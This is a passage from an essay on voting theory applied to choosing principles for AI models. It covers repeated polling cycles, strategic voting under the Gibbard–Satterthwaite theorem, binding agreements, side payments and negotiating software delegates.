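Autonomy is the Condorcet winner, and seven of the 12 voters rank Candour last or joint last. In the first poll, each voter approves every option she does not rank last, which gives Autonomy 7 votes, Benefit 6 and Candour 5. The six who approved both Autonomy and Benefit see that these two are leading, so each now approves only her favourite. Autonomy falls to 4 and Benefit to 3, and Candour wins with 5. Seeing Candour win, the six approve both options again, and the first result returns. The polls alternate indefinitely, so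 the winner depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even. This happens even if 15% of voters ignore each new poll.

Kloeckner simulated 100,000 random electorates for each of several patterns of opinion, with six options, to find out how common such failures are. Among those with a Condorcet winner, he counted the electorates in which repeated polls could settle on another option or enter a cycle that sometimes elected another option. When everybody followed the Leader Rule, this was possible in at most 1.3% of them, and in none when opinion lay along a single line. When voters also refused to approve anything below a personal threshold, the figure ranged from 3% to 15% and was highest when opinion lay along a single line.

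That last result complicates two of the remedies for cycles. Deliberation is meant to arrange opinion along one line, and asking people on the ballot whether they could accept a principle encourages them to apply a fixed threshold. Either measure may help by itself, but in these simulations repeated polling disrupted the combination most. A developer who uses both would do better to hold one vote without publishing interim results.

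### When to reveal an intention

Announcing intentions would matter less if an honest vote were always a voter's best vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that no voting method can guarantee this if it has no dictator, accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner and can elect any of at least three options. Every such method has at least one situation in which a voter gains by lying while everyone else votes honestly. To recognise such a situation, the voter has to know something about the other votes, and announcements provide that knowledge.

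Who gains from an announcement depends on the details. In the earlier plurality vote, there is one voter per group and Autonomy wins ties. If voter 3 announces that she will vote for Candour, voter 2 learns that she can elect Candour by voting for it too, so voter 3 gets her favourite. Voter 1 would prefer everybody to keep quiet, because Autonomy would then win the tie. She could try to prevent this outcome by promising to vote for Benefit, but voter 2 has no reason to believe her. If voter 2 relied on the promise and stayed with Benefit, voter 1 could vote for Autonomy after all and win.

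Talking also helps when two people could each gain by lying but would get a worse result if both did. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) gives an example in which four people use the Borda count, and ties again go to Autonomy. Two rank the options Autonomy, Benefit, Candour, one ranks them Benefit, Candour, Autonomy, and one ranks them Candour, Benefit, Autonomy. Benefit wins with 5 points, against 4 for Autonomy and 3 for Candour. If one of the first two voters falsely ranks Benefit last, all three options have 4 points and Autonomy wins. If both do it, Candour wins with 5 points, which is the worst result for them. They have the same preferences, so a short conversation can settle which of them should lie, but it doesn't make the ballots more accurate.

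The risk of such mistakes is not enough to keep voters honest. Slinko and White prove that under every method covered by the theorem, a voter can sometimes gain from a *safe* lie. A lie is safe if, however many voters with her preferences tell it, she ends up no worse off than if they had all been honest. This assumes that everyone with different preferences votes sincerely, which is hard to count on once people have announced their plans.

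*How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* (Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine, 2018) studies strategic voting when voters are unsure of one another's preferences. In the paper's example, two children, Leela and Sunil, vote on a film. Sunil ranks *Cars* first, *Brave* second and *Alice in Wonderland* third. He does not know whether Leela has the same ranking or the opposite one. Their mother breaks ties in favour of *Brave*, then *Alice*, then *Cars*. If Sunil votes for *Cars* and Leela votes for *Alice*, the tie goes to *Alice*, the film he likes least, so if he is cautious he votes for *Brave*.

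If Leela also likes *Cars* best, she gains by saying so, because she and Sunil can then both vote for it. If she has the opposite ranking, telling the truth does not help her, since *Brave* wins either way. Bakhtiari and colleagues consider only truthful announcements, but if Leela liked *Alice* best, she could claim to prefer *Cars*, wait for Sunil to vote for it, and then vote for *Alice*, which would win the tie. A cautious Sunil should therefore discount her claim even when it is true, so an honest Leela loses the benefit of announcing her preference.

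Bakhtiari and colleagues also show that, under plurality voting, someone who knows only her own preferences can never be certain that a false vote will help, because everyone else may agree with her, in which case her favourite will win anyway. They credit a 2011 paper by Vincent Conitzer, Toby Walsh and Lirong Xia with a related result for several other voting rules. Labellers who compare AI responses without seeing one another's choices have some of this protection against false votes, but a panel loses it when its members announce their intentions.

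### Binding agreements

Stodder's students broke their promises because the promises weren't binding. If a signed agreement between two groups is final, the chain of offers ends with the first agreement, and the outcome depends on which two groups sign it.

Suppose the groups take turns making one proposal each, in an order everybody knows, and each prefers its second choice to no agreement. Group 1 goes first, then group 2, then group 3. If group 3's turn came, it would offer Candour to group 2, which would accept. Candour is group 1's last choice, so group 1 would accept Benefit if group 2 offered it on the turn before. Benefit is group 3's last choice, so group 3 accepts when group 1 opens by offering Autonomy, which is group 1's favourite. Group 1 also gets its favourite if groups 2 and 3 swap turns, and since the example is symmetrical, any group that goes first gets its favourite.

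If agreements stay open until a deadline, the group that makes the final offer has an advantage. It can always break an agreement that would leave it with its last choice, so it ends up with its first or second. Binding agreements thus replace endless bargaining with a decision, but the developer who sets the order of the talks or the deadline has a large influence on that decision.

### Side payments

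One group might also pay another to keep its side of a bargain. Payments let people express how strongly they care, which rankings cannot do. But payments cannot create a stable agreement in the three-group example, however strong or weak the preferences are.

Suppose the three groups settle on Benefit, with some payments between them. If one group receives more than it pays, the other two can drop it, choose Benefit by themselves and keep the money. So in a stable settlement no group can be a net receiver, and therefore none can be a net payer. But without net payments, groups 1 and 3 will abandon Benefit for Autonomy, which they both prefer. The same argument applies to Autonomy and Candour.

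In the earlier addition example, group 1 values Autonomy at 10 and Benefit at 9, while group 2 values Benefit at 10, Candour at 1 and Autonomy at 0. Group 2 can keep group 1 supporting Benefit by giving it 2 points, which leaves group 2 with 8. Group 3 values Candour at 10 and Benefit at 0, so it can now offer group 2 Candour plus 8 points. Group 2 would then have 9 and group 3 would have 2, so both gain. Because group 2 gave points to group 1, group 3 can win it over with a smaller offer than it would otherwise have needed.

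Payments and trades can do more when people's aims are compatible. *Negotiable Votes* (Grandi, Grossi and Turrini, 2014) considers votes on several yes-or-no questions. Suppose three people vote on three principles for an assistant: to name its sources, to use plain language, and to mention cheaper alternatives. Each person cares about a different principle and votes against the other two. Every principle loses two to one, so nobody gets what she wants, yet no one can do better alone than by voting honestly. If they agreed to approve all three, everyone would be satisfied. In the paper's model, voters can offer one another payments before the vote, and the paper identifies conditions under which this removes such bad results and sustains good ones.

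Their voters each have a goal that they will not compromise on and are willing to make deals about everything else. The agreement is much less secure if each person mildly dislikes the other two principles. Any two people would then prefer to drop the third person's principle. The person left out could offer one of the pair a better deal to change partners, and the bargaining would cycle as it does in the three-group example.

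Payments also raise a fairness problem that the models don't address, because a group with more money can buy more agreement without caring more about the question. A developer who wanted payments to reveal strength of preference would have to give everyone the same budget of points, which brings back the problems with equal budgets in the auction Yudkowsky suggested.

### Large publics and software delegates

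Three delegates can sign a contract and see whether the others have kept it. This doesn't work for a million voters, because nobody can check an individual's promise under a secret ballot, and each person has so little influence that she may see no point in keeping it. Organisations such as parties, unions or patient groups could bargain for their members, but they would need a way to make members follow the agreement, and people who belong to no organisation would be left out. For most large publics, announcing intentions will mean publishing polls, with the results described above.

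Software could remove some of these practical limits. If each person had an AI representative that acted on her preferences, the representatives could exchange offers in seconds. They could also commit themselves in code that the others could inspect, which would prevent them from breaking promises in the final vote, as Stodder's students did. But people's preferences would still form a cycle, so the core would still be empty. Without binding contracts, the representatives would complete more rounds of bargaining before the deadline, and with binding contracts, the result would depend on which representatives signed first.

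Opening a representative's code to inspection also reveals what its owner would settle for, and the others can use this against her. In the three-group example, if the others can see that a representative would accept its second choice, those who prefer a different outcome will never offer it its first. Its owner would then have a reason to give it false preferences, and the negotiation would start from rankings that nobody holds.
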